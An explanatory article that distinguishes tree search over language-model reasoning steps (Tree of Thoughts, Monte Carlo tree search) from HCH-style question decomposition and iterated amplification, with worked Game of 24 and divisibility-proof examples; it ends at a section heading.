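# How tree search over reasoning steps differs from HCH-style question decomposition

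## Language-model reasoning, HCH and why the two are mixed up

Tree search over reasoning steps and HCH both organise a large amount of thinking about one question. In tree search, a language model proposes several possible next steps towards an answer, and a program scores them and continues from the best. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. In it, a person answers a hard question by passing smaller questions to copies of themselves, who may do the same. Engineers have built many versions of tree search since 2023. Nobody can build HCH exactly, but alignment researchers have proposed ways of training AI systems to approximate it.

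Tree search over reasoning steps and HCH-style question decomposition both branch, and writers sometimes describe one in words that fit the other. Readers can then mistake evidence that search improves a model's answers for evidence that HCH works as an alignment proposal.

### Calls, chains and extra computation

A large language model is a program that continues a passage of text by repeatedly producing the next token (a word or part of a word) and adding it to the passage. A call is one use of the model, in which it receives a prompt and returns a reply. The model carries nothing over to the next call unless the surrounding software copies the earlier text into the new prompt.

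In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. If a canteen has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more, the model writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and then that 3 + 6 = 9, instead of producing the 9 at once. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) calls each piece of text that serves as an intermediate step a "thought". Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs) to make models better at reasoning this way, as Ord describes in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. A single call to a recent model can therefore contain a lot of reasoning, including approaches that the model tries and abandons.

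Another option is to use more model calls on the same question. The simplest method, self-consistency, asks the model the question many times and takes the most common final answer. Other methods use the calls to revise a draft, compare possible next steps or answer separate parts of the question. The extra computation can be large. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) reports that OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini, and that extra computation helps most on tasks where someone can objectively verify the solution, such as certain kinds of mathematics and programming.

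### Searching for a step, delegating a question

Tree search uses its model calls to explore alternatives. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the root of the tree as the problem, each further node as a state (the problem plus all the thoughts on one path so far) and each edge as the addition of one thought. In the Game of 24, for example, the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model might propose 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, or 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13. An evaluator, often the same model under a different prompt, then marks each state "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The first state is two steps from success, since 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. The second is a dead end, and a good evaluator lets the program drop it. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a variant that estimates a step's value by repeatedly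 playing the problem out from that step and averaging the results.

HCH answers a question by breaking it into parts. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who proposed it, starts from a person who can consult a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as that person would if they could consult the same machine. Someone asked whether a town should build a flood barrier might ask the machine how often the river floods, what a flood costs and what the barrier would cost, then weigh the three answers. Each of these three questions is a subquestion, a distinct question whose answer helps with the larger one. Delegation means giving a subquestion to a separate copy of the person, who returns only the answer. Christiano offered HCH as a precise model of a person's considered judgment, but admitted that the model was problematic.

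Iterated amplification is the training scheme that developed around this idea. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, describes it as a loop. Developers start with a weak model and amplify it by calling it many times to get a better answer than one call would give. For instance, they might have it break a question into pieces and answer each piece separately. They then distil this slow procedure by training the model to produce the same answers directly, and repeat both steps with the improved model.

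Amplification is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check directly. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and Christiano worries that nobody knows where to get one that faithfully tracks what people care about. A developer can mark a sum right or wrong, but there is no answer key for whether a town's flood policy is wise, and a person who reads only the final recommendation may be unable to tell a sound one from a plausible one. Amplification is supposed to supply something to train on in such cases by building the answer out of judgments small enough for a person, or a model of that person, to make well.

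Proving a theorem can involve either way of spending effort. A mathematician may try induction, then contradiction, then an explicit construction. All three attempts aim at the same statement, so once one succeeds the other two are unnecessary. But the theorem may instead follow from three lemmas. These are different statements, which the mathematician could hand to different colleagues, and the proof is incomplete until all three are proved. The attempts are OR branches, of which only one needs to succeed, and the lemmas are AND branches, all of which must be right. Tree search is built around OR branches and HCH around AND branches. Yao and colleagues mention the different ways to prove the same theorem to illustrate why it helps to sample more than one line of reasoning.

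### Where the confusion comes from

The two procedures are mixed up partly because people draw both as a root with lines fanning out below it, and the drawings don't show what the lines mean. In a search tree, each line leads from a state to a longer state, and the finished solution is one path from top to bottom. In a drawing of HCH, each line stands for a subquestion going down and an answer coming back up, and the person at the top combines the answers into the solution.

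Besta, Memedi and colleagues (2024) base a classification on such pictures in their survey, *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts*. They sort prompting methods by the shape of the graph that the reasoning forms, with a node for each thought and an edge wherever one thought depends on another. They deliberately define edges broadly. If a model rewrites a paragraph, an edge runs from the old version to the new one, and if it sorts a list by splitting it, edges run from the whole list to each of the shorter lists. The classification therefore groups search with decomposition and separates closely related decomposition methods, as a few entries from the survey's main comparison show.

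| Method | What the extra calls do | Class in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | Attempt the whole question repeatedly; the most common answer wins | Tree of depth one |
| Tree of Thoughts | Propose and score alternative next steps | Tree |
| Dynamic Least-to-Most | Solve the nested parts of a question, from the bottom up | Tree |
| Least-to-Most | List subquestions and answer them in order | Chain |
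| Branch-Solve-Merge | Split a task, solve the parts and merge the results | Graph |

Classifying methods by the shape of their graph is reasonable in a survey concerned with cost and speed, since the distance between input and output in the graph affects how long a user waits. Besta and colleagues also record the order in which each method works through its graph, and they discuss task decomposition under its own heading. Still, a reader who knows only that a method is classed as a "tree" can't tell whether its branches are competing alternatives or parts that each contribute to the answer.

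The vocabulary is a second source of confusion. In the original paper, Yao and colleagues list four choices that the designer of a tree search has to make, and they call the first "thought decomposition", by which they mean choosing the size of a step. A thought should be small enough for the model to produce varied and promising candidates, yet big enough for the evaluator to judge whether it helps. A single token is usually too small and a whole book too big. A thought is a word or so in a crossword, one line of arithmetic in the Game of 24, and a paragraph-long plan in a creative-writing task. Thought decomposition therefore divides a line of reasoning into steps without handing part of the question to anyone else.

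Later writers repeated the word and sometimes used it more loosely. *Plan of Thoughts* (2024) explains "thought decomposition" as breaking each problem into "distinct, incremental steps towards a solution", which is accurate, though a hurried reader could mistake the steps for subquestions. In a blog post on language-model agents, Weng (2023) puts Tree of Thoughts under the heading "Task Decomposition", in the same passage as prompts that ask a model to list the subgoals of a task. Weng describes the search correctly, and only the heading is misleading. In *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, Sharon (2026) criticizes the inconsistent terminology across the research communities working on these methods, and uses a better name for the same design choice, the "granularity of thoughts".

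*Tree of Problems* (Zebaze, Sagot and Bawden, 2024) is a more tangled case. Its abstract describes Tree of Thoughts as dividing a complex problem into "paths of subproblems" and introduces its own method as a simpler version. But that method is purely decomposition. One component splits a problem into smaller problems of the same type, a second solves the smallest ones, and a third merges the solutions level by level until it reaches the top. Later, the paper distinguishes the two methods, noting that the states in Tree of Thoughts are partial solutions, whereas Tree of Problems neither searches over a tree of thoughts nor scores its nodes. Without the alternatives, the evaluator and the search, Tree of Problems keeps little of Tree of Thoughts except the tree structure.

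Their results suggest how much the difference can matter. On sorting lists of 32 digits with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model already old by 2026, they report 68% accuracy for splitting and merging, against 17% for the best Tree of Thoughts configuration and 2% for plain chain-of-thought. Splitting and merging took seven calls per list: four to sort quarters, two to merge those into halves and one to merge the halves. Sorting suits this method unusually well because merge sort already specifies how to divide the list and put it back together. On three other tasks, including counting objects and multi-step arithmetic, the same method did slightly worse than chain-of-thought. The results therefore don't show which approach is better in general, but they do show that two procedures with similar diagrams can perform very differently on the same task.

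Introductory material from two large companies is even less accurate. IBM's *What is tree of thoughts prompting?* describes the method as generating text hierarchically, with a "central topic or idea leading to branching subtopics and details". That describes an essay outline, where the writer keeps every branch. A little later on the same page, IBM explains the method correctly with a sudoku example, in which the model tries a number, runs into a contradiction, backtracks and tries another. IBM doesn't mention that the two descriptions conflict.

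Amazon Web Services' *What is Prompt Engineering?* makes the same mistake in its example. It correctly defines the technique as generating possible next steps and exploring them with a tree search. But in the example, the model is asked "What are the effects of climate change?", proposes listing the environmental effects and listing the social effects, and then elaborates on each. A complete answer needs both lists, so the example shows a question being split into parts rather than a search among alternatives.

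The mistake also happens in the other direction. Under Christiano's post on AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that learned with the help of MCTS, one commenter took the tree in amplification for a search tree. The commenter guessed that the model must be searching through many outputs of its own in the hope that one would prove stable under repetition. The commenter then withdrew the guess in an edit, and in a later reply said they had just realised that the tree "was always intended to be something like task decomposition". This is the clearest case here because the commenter explicitly identified the error, but it involves only one reader. The explainers and headings contain wording that could mislead, but they don't show how many people it has misled.

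The word "amplification" adds to the confusion because it has a broad and a narrow sense. Broadly, it means any procedure that calls a system many times to get better output than one call gives. Forethought uses it this way, describing AlphaGo Zero's search and Christiano's proposal as instances of a single idea, and Christiano draws the same comparison in his post. Tree search and self-consistency are both amplification in this sense. The narrow sense, amplification by delegation, is the procedure modelled on HCH, in which a person, or a model of one, splits a question, delegates the parts and combines the answers.

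It is easy to mistake a result in one sense for a result in the other. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues had a model answer unlabelled questions by chain-of-thought, used self-consistency to select its high-confidence answers, and trained the model on those. Online discussion of the paper linked it to iterated amplification, and one participant suggested that sceptics of amplification could use such systems to look for its failures. Both involve a loop in which the model first uses more computation to produce better answers and then learns to give them directly. But Huang and colleagues' method does not delegate subquestions, since it uses all the extra calls for fresh attempts at the whole question.

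## How tree search over reasoning steps works

In a tree search, the language model writes and judges possible next steps, while an ordinary program stores the tree, picks the state to extend next and drops states that score badly. The program has to send the model the relevant line of reasoning with every call, as Sharon stresses. When a search "backtracks", the program goes back to an earlier state and sends the model that one instead.

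### The state and the four design choices

Yao and colleagues write a state as s = [x, z₁, …, zᵢ], where x is the original problem and z₁ to zᵢ are the thoughts on one path so far. Adding a thought produces a longer state, [x, z₁, …, zᵢ, zᵢ₊₁]. Every node in the tree therefore contains the whole original problem and is an attempt at solving it. Two nodes at the same depth are alternative attempts that differ in at least one step.

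Software sometimes abbreviates the state, which can make a step in the search look like a new and smaller question. Hugging Face's *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025) reproduces the prompts from the original code. In the Game of 24, the prompt for the next step contains only the numbers that are left, so after 13 − 9 = 4, the model receives 4, 4 and 10. Reaching 24 from these numbers still finishes the original puzzle, and there is no other result to wait for. The program also keeps the full path, because the model needs it at the end to write out the complete equation.

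The designer of a tree search chooses a step size, a generator, an evaluator and a search order. The step size largely determines how deep the tree goes. A Game of 24 puzzle takes three equations and then a final call that writes them as one expression. In the creative-writing task, where the model must write four paragraphs that end with four given sentences, one thought is a plan, so the tree has two levels, one of plans and one of finished passages. Sharon mentions a method in which a single thought may be one step or the entire rest of the solution, so a node's depth is a poor indicator of how close it is to an answer.

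The generator produces k candidates for the next thought in one of two ways. For long thoughts such as plans, the program sends the same prompt k times and collects independent samples, which tend to differ. Independent samples of short thoughts would often be identical, so the program instead requests a list of different next steps in a single call. Lists can still be repetitive. When Hugging Face ran the puzzle 1, 1, 1, 8, GPT-4 generated seven first equations, four of which left 1, 1 and 8. Sharon thinks lists are often less varied than independent samples, because models trained on human preferences tend to fall back on a few likely lines of reasoning.

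The evaluator can score each state separately or compare several states and vote. In the Game of 24, it scores them separately. The model tries a few combinations of the remaining numbers and ends with one of the three labels. The program asks three times per state and adds up the scores: 20 for "sure", 1 for "maybe" ("likely" in the code) and 0.001 for "impossible". Hugging Face calls these weights ad hoc.

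The labels are guesses, as two of the prompt's worked examples show. The examples for 5, 6, 6 and 5, 7, 8 each contain two failed attempts to make 24, a remark that the numbers are "within a reasonable range", and the label "likely". But 24 can be made from the first set (5 × 6 − 6) and not from the second. A search can still succeed despite such errors as long as the evaluator ranks good states above bad ones often enough.

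Voting suits tasks where scoring each candidate separately would mean little. It is hard to say whether a plan for a story deserves a six or a seven, but easier to say which of five plans is best. In the creative-writing task, the model produces five plans and votes five times, and the program keeps the winner. They then repeat the process with five passages written from that plan. As Sharon points out, votes only rank the candidates that the model compared with one another, so the program can't use them to rank states from different parts of the tree.

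### Search order

Breadth-first search works through the tree level by level. The program starts with the bare problem and uses the generator to extend it. The evaluator scores all the new states, and the program keeps the best b, where b is the width of the search. It then extends each of those states, pools the results and keeps the best b again. It repeats this until it reaches the last level, where it returns the top-scoring state. Yao and colleagues used b = 5 for the Game of 24 and b = 1 for creative writing.

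Specialists would call this beam search, since plain breadth-first search keeps every state. With eight candidates per state and three levels, an unpruned tree has 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 states at the bottom, whereas a search of width five never extends more than five states per level. But the program never reconsiders a state it has dropped, so if the evaluator wrongly rejects the only good first step, the search fails.

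Depth-first search follows one path as far as it can. The program extends a promising candidate, then picks a promising candidate from the results and extends that, and so on. If a state scores below a fixed threshold, the program prunes it and never explores the states that could have followed from it. When a state has no usable candidates left, the program backtracks to the parent and tries the next alternative there. It can stop as soon as one path reaches a solution.

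Yao and colleagues used depth-first search for crosswords, where a solution can take ten steps. Sharon similarly finds that designers of other systems usually compare many alternatives at each level when solutions are short, but tend to follow one path to its end before comparing it with others when solutions are longer. The survey is small, and Sharon doesn't claim that solution length causes the choice.

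### A Game of 24 by hand

The puzzle 4, 9, 10, 13 has 36 possible first equations. There are six pairs of numbers, and each pair has a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients. The generator proposes only some of these, and the search never considers an opening that the generator leaves out. Suppose it proposes five and the evaluator gives each state the same label all three times:

| First equation | Numbers left | Label | Score |
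|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure | 60 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | sure | 60 |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | maybe | 3 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | impossible | 0.003 |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | impossible | 0.003 |

The "maybe" is a plausible mistake. Quick attempts with 5, 10 and 13 give 28 (their sum) and 26 (13 × 10 ÷ 5), which are close to 24, but no combination of the three gives 24. The first "sure" is easy to reach because 4, 4, 10 is one of the worked examples in the evaluation prompt.

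To keep the example short, suppose the width is two. The program keeps the two states that score 60, drops the other three, and extends the two it kept. From 4, 4, 10, the model might propose 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and 4 + 4 = 8, which leaves 8 and 10. The evaluator marks 4 and 6 "sure", since 4 × 6 = 24, and marks 8 and 10 "impossible", since no operation on them gives 24. From 6, 9, 13, the model might propose 13 − 9 = 4, which also leaves 4 and 6, and 6 + 9 = 15, which leaves 13 and 15 and can't lead to 24.

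Both states kept in this round have 4 and 6 left. They are the same calculation in a different order, so a duplicate takes up half of the search's width. The program doesn't detect this because it compares the states' scores, not their meanings. Sharon lists detecting such duplicates reliably as an open problem. It is easy here, where a program could compare the remaining numbers, but hard when a state is several sentences of prose.

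On the third level, 4 × 6 = 24 scores higher than alternatives such as 4 + 6 = 10. The full path is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24, and a last call combines these steps into (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24. The path with the two subtractions in the other order gets an equal score, but the program returns only one of them.

Depth-first search could reach the same answer by a longer route. Hugging Face's version continues from any state that scores at least 3, so three "maybes" are just enough. If 9 − 4 = 5 came first in the list, the program would prompt the model for next steps from 5, 10 and 13. The model might suggest 13 − 5 = 8, 10 + 5 = 15 and 10 − 5 = 5. Each leaves a pair that can't make 24, so all three fall below the threshold. The program would then return to the original four numbers and try 13 − 9 = 4.

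### The same procedure as classical search

Sharon describes Tree of Thoughts in the terms of classical search. A classical search problem has an initial state, a successor function that lists the states reachable in one step, and a goal test that returns true or false. Many algorithms also use a path cost g, the cost of reaching a state, and a heuristic h, an estimate of the remaining cost. They extend the state with the lowest total, f = g + h.

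In Tree of Thoughts, the initial state is the problem with no thoughts added. The generator is the successor function, although it returns only a sample of the possible steps, which may differ each time. The evaluator supplies the heuristic, which usually estimates how likely a state is to succeed, whereas a classical heuristic estimates the remaining distance to the goal. A higher value is therefore better, and the program can't simply add it to a path cost. Many implementations have no path cost.

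Sharon illustrates the translation with toy blocks. Block A sits on B, B sits on C, and the goal is to have C on B. After two moves along one path, A is on the table and B is on A, and the model proposes three next moves. Moving A onto C is illegal because B is on top of A, so a validity check removes it. Moving C onto B is the third move and leaves none remaining, so f = 3 + 0 = 3. Moving B to the table is also the third move, but the model estimates that at least one more is needed, so f = 3 + 1 = 4. The program picks the state with the lower f, and a simulator then confirms that C is on B.

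That last confirmation is the goal test, which Sharon separates from the evaluator because some accounts of Tree of Thoughts treat them as the same thing. The evaluator predicts whether an unfinished attempt will succeed, while the goal test checks whether a finished one has. In the Game of 24, the evaluator's "sure" predicts that 4, 4 and 10 can make 24, whereas a goal test would check that the final expression uses each original number exactly once and equals 24. This check is useful because a finished attempt can be wrong. On 1, 1, 1, 8, a single chain-of-thought attempt in Hugging Face's run ended with ((1 + 1) × 8) + 1 = 24, but that expression equals 17.

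A few lines of code could test an expression like that, but a search may not include them. In the breadth-first search that Hugging Face reproduces, the model scores the final expressions under another prompt, and the program returns the highest-scoring one, even if it is wrong. Sharon notes that in several mathematics systems, researchers establish correctness by comparing the result with a reference answer, which isn't available to the search while it runs. Creative writing has no formal test, so the model serves as both evaluator and goal test. Pruning then removes the passages the model rated lower, which may have been good.

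Classical search can also offer guarantees that Tree of Thoughts can't. The best-known algorithm, A*, finds the shortest path to a solution provided that its heuristic never overestimates the remaining distance. The implementations in Sharon's survey all use learned estimates, usually from a language model, rather than heuristics calculated from an explicit model of the task. Nothing prevents those estimates from being too high.

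### Monte Carlo tree search over reasoning steps

The evaluator in Tree of Thoughts judges a state largely by inspecting it. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead continues from a state until the problem ends, then uses the result to revise its estimate for every step on that path. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu et al., 2023) applies MCTS to language models under the name RAP. In its block-stacking task, the program lists the legal moves, and the model predicts how the blocks will be arranged after each one. The search uses these predictions in place of an outside simulator.

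The search repeats a cycle of four phases until it has used up its budget. The first phase, selection, starts at the root and walks down the existing tree, choosing one step at each node until it reaches a node with no children. The difficulty is that a step with a good record deserves more attention, but a step with a poor record may only have had bad luck in one or two trials. Hao and colleagues use a standard formula called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which chooses the step a with the highest value of

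Q(s, a) + w × √( ln N(s) / N(c(s, a)) )

Here s is the current state and a is a step available from it. Q(s, a) is the estimated future reward of taking that step, based on the results so far. N(s) is the number of times the search has visited s, and N(c(s, a)) is the same count for c(s, a), the child node that the step leads to. ln is the natural logarithm. The weight w sets how strongly the search favours steps it has rarely tried.

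Suppose a search on 4, 9, 10, 13 has visited the root ten times, and w = 1. Each playout scores 1 if it reaches 24 and 0 otherwise. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.30.

- 13 − 9 = 4 has had six visits and four successes, so its value is 0.67 + √(2.30 / 6) = 0.67 + 0.62 = 1.29.
- 10 − 4 = 6 has had three visits and one success, so its value is 0.33 + √(2.30 / 3) = 0.33 + 0.88 = 1.21.
- 9 − 4 = 5 has had one visit and no success, so its value is 0 + √(2.30 / 1) = 1.52.

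The search selects 9 − 4 = 5, the step with the worst record, because one failure is weak evidence. If that step fails again, its value drops to 1.09, and the search returns to 13 − 9 = 4, which then has the highest value, 1.30. A smaller w would have given rarely tried steps less of an advantage. With w = 0.5, the search would have selected 13 − 9 = 4 immediately, because its value would have been 0.98, compared with 0.76 for 9 − 4 = 5.

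Next, in the expansion phase, the model proposes several steps from the selected node and predicts the state after each, and the program adds these states to the tree as children. In the simulation phase, the search continues from there to an end state. Hao and colleagues have the model generate a few candidates at every step of the simulation and take the one with the best immediate reward, leaving out the parts of the reward that take a lot of computation. Finally, back-propagation passes the rewards back up the path and updates Q for each step on it, so the next selection uses better estimates.

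The rules of Go determine who won a playout, but a chain of reasoning has no such rules unless someone supplies them. Most of the rewards in RAP come from the model, including the probability it assigns to a step and the probability that it answers "Yes" when asked whether the step is correct. For block-stacking problems, Hao and colleagues add a reward for each goal condition that the new arrangement meets, but the model also predicts that arrangement. Averaging many playouts reduces random error, but it can't correct an error that the model makes every time.

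### What comes back, and what happens to the rest

Tree of Thoughts returns one path or the answer at the end of it. MCTS ends with a large tree, so it needs a rule for extracting a result. It can start at the root and take the step with the highest Q each time, take the path to the leaf with the most visits, or take the path that earned the highest reward. Hao and colleagues found that the last rule often worked best. For mathematics problems, where only the final answer matters, they can also pool the answers from different cycles. As in self-consistency, each path arrives at a complete answer to the original problem, and pooling determines which answer to give.

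Discarded branches contribute no content to the result. In breadth-first search, the program never extends a dropped state, and nothing written there appears in later prompts. In MCTS, a failed branch has more influence because its rewards lower the estimates for the steps that led to it, which steers the search elsewhere. But only those numbers carry over, so if a playout produces a useful fact before going wrong, the model doesn't see that fact when it works on another branch.

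Recent methods keep this framework and replace some of its parts. In *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) handle duplicates by having a small language model check whether any two of the generator's candidates imply each other. The program merges those that do, and selection then chooses between groups of equivalent steps. It uses a variant of UCT that gives extra weight to groups whose steps the model was likely to produce, on the theory that a model tends to generate better steps more often.

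Lee and colleagues also changed when the search begins and ends. Their program first collects ten ordinary chain-of-thought answers and measures how much they disagree. If they mostly agree, it returns the most common answer and builds no tree. Otherwise it searches, and it stops early once one answer has gathered enough reward. In most of their tests, redesigning the search saved more model calls than skipping it on some questions. Even a small tree takes many calls, since eight first steps in the Game of 24 already need 24 evaluations at three per state.

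In *SYMPHONY*, Zhu, Tang and Yue (2026) change both the generator and the evaluator. They argue that one model tends to produce similar candidates however often it is sampled, so they draw candidates from three different models. A formula much like UCT picks the model for each call, favouring those whose earlier steps scored well and those it has seldom used. The chosen model also gives each state a value and a confidence, and the program reduces the value more the closer the confidence is to 0.5. A value of 0.8 falls to about 0.54 at a confidence of 0.9 and to about 0.25 at 0.5. Oddly, the formula is symmetrical, so a confidence of 0.1 reduces the value by the same amount as a confidence of 0.9.

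SYMPHONY is also an exception to the rule that failed branches leave only numbers behind. When a path fails, one of the models writes a short note on what went wrong, and the program adds it to all three models' later prompts, so a discarded branch can affect the wording of future attempts. The note is still advice for another try at the same problem, and the final answer comes from a successful path that does not include the failed one.

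## How HCH answers a question by delegating parts of it

In HCH, a person reads every answer to the subquestions they delegate and decides how to interpret it, whereas a tree search can discard most of what the model writes and still return a good answer.

### The definition

Christiano wrote the definition in January 2016 and republished it in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), where he names the person with the question-answering machine Hugh. The machine imitates a Hugh who has the machine himself, so the imitated Hugh can consult it too, which brings in a further Hugh, and so on. As an equation:

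HCH(Q) = H(Q, with access to HCH)

Here Q is any question, and H gives Hugh's answer to a question when he can consult a particular machine. HCH appears on both sides, so the equation is a condition the machine must satisfy rather than steps for building it.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines Amp(M), for any question-answering model M, as the procedure in which a human answers questions with access to M. If the human is Hugh and M is an unreliable calculator, Amp(M) is Hugh answering questions with an unreliable calculator. HCH is a fixed point of Amp, which means that when Hugh consults HCH, he gives the same answers HCH already gives.

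In an earlier version of the idea, which *Epistemology of HCH* quotes, Christiano gives the person a few days for each question and an oracle that replies immediately. With unlimited time, Hugh would have little reason to delegate. If he had to wait for replies, the entire tree of copies would have to finish within his few days. Real people take time to reply, a problem the research organisation Ought discusses in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Ought prefers to pause the time limit whenever someone delegates, then pass that person's notes to a new worker once the reply arrives.

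### How the recursion ends

The definition includes no rule for when Hugh should stop consulting the machine. Richard Kennaway, commenting on Christiano's post, asked how the process could end. If Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, then a perfect imitation of Hugh does the same, and so does the imitation it consults.

Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that it depends on Hugh's strategy. Hugh can answer a question himself if he knows how. Otherwise, he splits it into subquestions, asks the machine each one separately, and works out the overall answer from the replies. Every copy follows the same rule, because every copy is Hugh. As long as the subquestions keep getting easier, each chain of them reaches a copy who can answer without help, and each copy's answer goes back to the copy who asked.

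If Hugh instead passes the question on unchanged, the result is an infinite chain of copies, none of whom works on it. The equation doesn't determine an answer in this case either. If Hugh just repeats the machine's reply to Q, then H(Q, with access to HCH) is HCH(Q), and the definition reduces to HCH(Q) = HCH(Q), which is true for any answer.

A loop of different questions has a similar effect. Suppose Hugh decides whether a witness is honest by asking whether her story is true, and decides whether her story is true by asking whether she is honest. The definition then allows both answers to be yes or both to be no. If Hugh instead asked the machine the same question he was given and always answered the opposite, no yes-or-no answer would satisfy the definition.

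Christiano accepts that the definition can have several solutions. Questions are "well-founded" if every chain of subquestions eventually stops. In reply to a commenter called cousin_it, he wrote that when they aren't, HCH has "a class of solutions" even for one particular person. cousin_it had suggested that some of these could be bad. For example, HCH might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. That would satisfy the definition, since each brainwashed copy would faithfully imitate the others. Christiano replied that if a bad solution exists, someone needs to do the work of ruling it out, and that he wouldn't count on a method "magically finding the answer".

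Vaniver suggests that Hugh send each subquestion with a count of how many times the original has been divided, or with the full list of questions above it. A copy could then notice that A depends on B, which depends on C, which depends on A. A copy can also reply that they couldn't make progress.

Ought describes a stricter limit, which it writes as f(x, n) = H(x, H_limit n), where x is the task and n is the maximum number of calls to the person. Each time Hugh delegates, he gives the copy part of his remaining budget, and the reply includes how much the copy used. Removing the limit gives HCH. The limit forces even a careless Hugh to stop. If every copy of Hugh passes the question on unchanged, the calls run out, the last copy has to answer alone, and the Hugh at the top receives an answer he could have written himself.

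Passing on the same question with notes on the progress so far is more useful than passing on the question alone. Alex Zhu describes this as one way to use HCH in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views. One copy works on a question for a while, then hands their notes to another copy, who continues.

Kennaway also objected that HCH would only give the answer Hugh would have reached without it, but faster. That is roughly right if the unaided Hugh has unlimited time and keeps perfect notes. But it is hardly a defect, because Zhu describes HCH as an attempt to capture what a person would think about a topic after thinking about it for arbitrarily long.

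### A conjecture and its lemmas

In Vaniver's example, Hugh doesn't know how to prove a mathematical conjecture, but he could prove it with lemmas A, B and C, so he asks the machine about each of them. The copy of Hugh who receives A can't prove it directly, but could with lemmas Aa, Ab and Ac. The copy who receives Aa sees how to prove it and returns the proof.

For example, suppose the conjecture is that n⁵ − n is divisible by 30 for every whole number n. One person could prove this in a few minutes, but the work on a harder problem would be divided in the same way.

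| Node | What the copy sees | What they delegate | What they return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Is n⁵ − n always divisible by 30? | A, B and C | Yes, with a proof that uses all three lemmas |
| A | Is n⁵ − n always divisible by 3? | Aa, Ab and Ac | Yes, since the three cases cover every n |
| Aa | Is it, if n is a multiple of 3? | Nothing | Yes, since n⁵ and n are both multiples of 3 |
| Ab | Is it, if n leaves remainder 1 on division by 3? | Nothing | Yes, since n⁵ also leaves remainder 1 |
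| Ac | Is it, if n leaves remainder 2 on division by 3? | Nothing | Yes, since n⁵ leaves the same remainder as 2⁵ = 32, which is 2 |
| B | Is n⁵ − n always divisible by 2? | Nothing | Yes, since n⁵ and n are both even or both odd |
| C | Is n⁵ − n always divisible by 5? | Nothing | Yes, after a check of the five possible remainders |

The copy working on Ab doesn't know that anyone is interested in the number 30, or that other copies are working on Aa and Ac. That copy sends a one-line proof to the copy who asked for it, and then has nothing more to do.

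The copy working on A combines the three replies. To do this, it has to add that every whole number leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 3, which none of the replies includes. Similarly, the Hugh at the top has to add that a number divisible by 2, 3 and 5 is divisible by 30. At every level, the copy who asked the subquestions combines the answers.

The replies might also be disproofs or admissions of failure. The copy working on A would then have to decide whether they could still reach a conclusion or needed to ask another question. Vaniver points out that this can be wasteful, because copies in different parts of the tree can't see each other's work and might prove the same useful lemma thousands of times.

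A copy can wait for the answer to one subquestion before choosing the next. For example, someone considering a flood barrier might first ask how high the river rises, then ask what a barrier of that height would cost.

Hubinger gives a more exact example in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), where the copies work out what a Turing machine would do. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Suppose a copy has to say which symbol is in a certain cell after step i, with the cell's position given relative to the head. They first ask what state the machine was in after step i − 1 and which symbol was under the head. They need the answer to work out which way the head moved next, and therefore which cell to ask about in their second subquestion.

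The chain of questions in this procedure always ends, because every question about step i leads only to questions about step i − 1, and a copy can answer a question about step 0 from the machine's starting position. Hubinger uses the procedure to prove that an ideal HCH could solve any problem that a computer can solve in exponential time, even though each copy does only a small calculation. The proof assumes a perfect machine and a person who follows the instructions without mistakes.

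### What a copy can see

In the 2016 definition, a copy of Hugh starts with the text of its question and whatever Hugh already knew. Beth Barnes, who worked on related proposals at OpenAI, said in an interview with Daniel Filan that researchers would need 30 different people to act out a tree with 30 nodes, because the people in different parts of the tree aren't supposed to have the whole context.

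Whoever asks a subquestion has to include everything the copy answering it will need. Ought notes that including everything fails even on a simple task such as sorting a list of a million items, because the list is too long for the first person to read.

Christiano later proposed a version called strong HCH, and people now usually call the original weak HCH. In strong HCH, a message can include pointers, which are short labels that stand for longer pieces of text. A copy can open a pointer to read the text or pass it on unopened. A copy can also send follow-up messages to another copy they have already consulted, who can see their earlier exchange, and can let other copies message that one too. This gives a copy access to far more information than their question contains, though they still read only a little of it at a time.

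These limits affect what the whole tree could achieve. cousin_it asked Christiano about a tree with ten levels in which each person has one day to think and can ask ten questions. That comes to about 1.1 billion days, or three million years. Christiano guessed that such a tree could roughly get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, but said most people were less optimistic.

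cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus. If so, perhaps no single copy would understand the theory they were helping to develop, and the knowledge would have to build up in what they wrote for each other. Zhu thinks that weak HCH would struggle with tasks like this, whereas strong HCH could keep the accumulated knowledge in a shared memory.

### A version that developers can train

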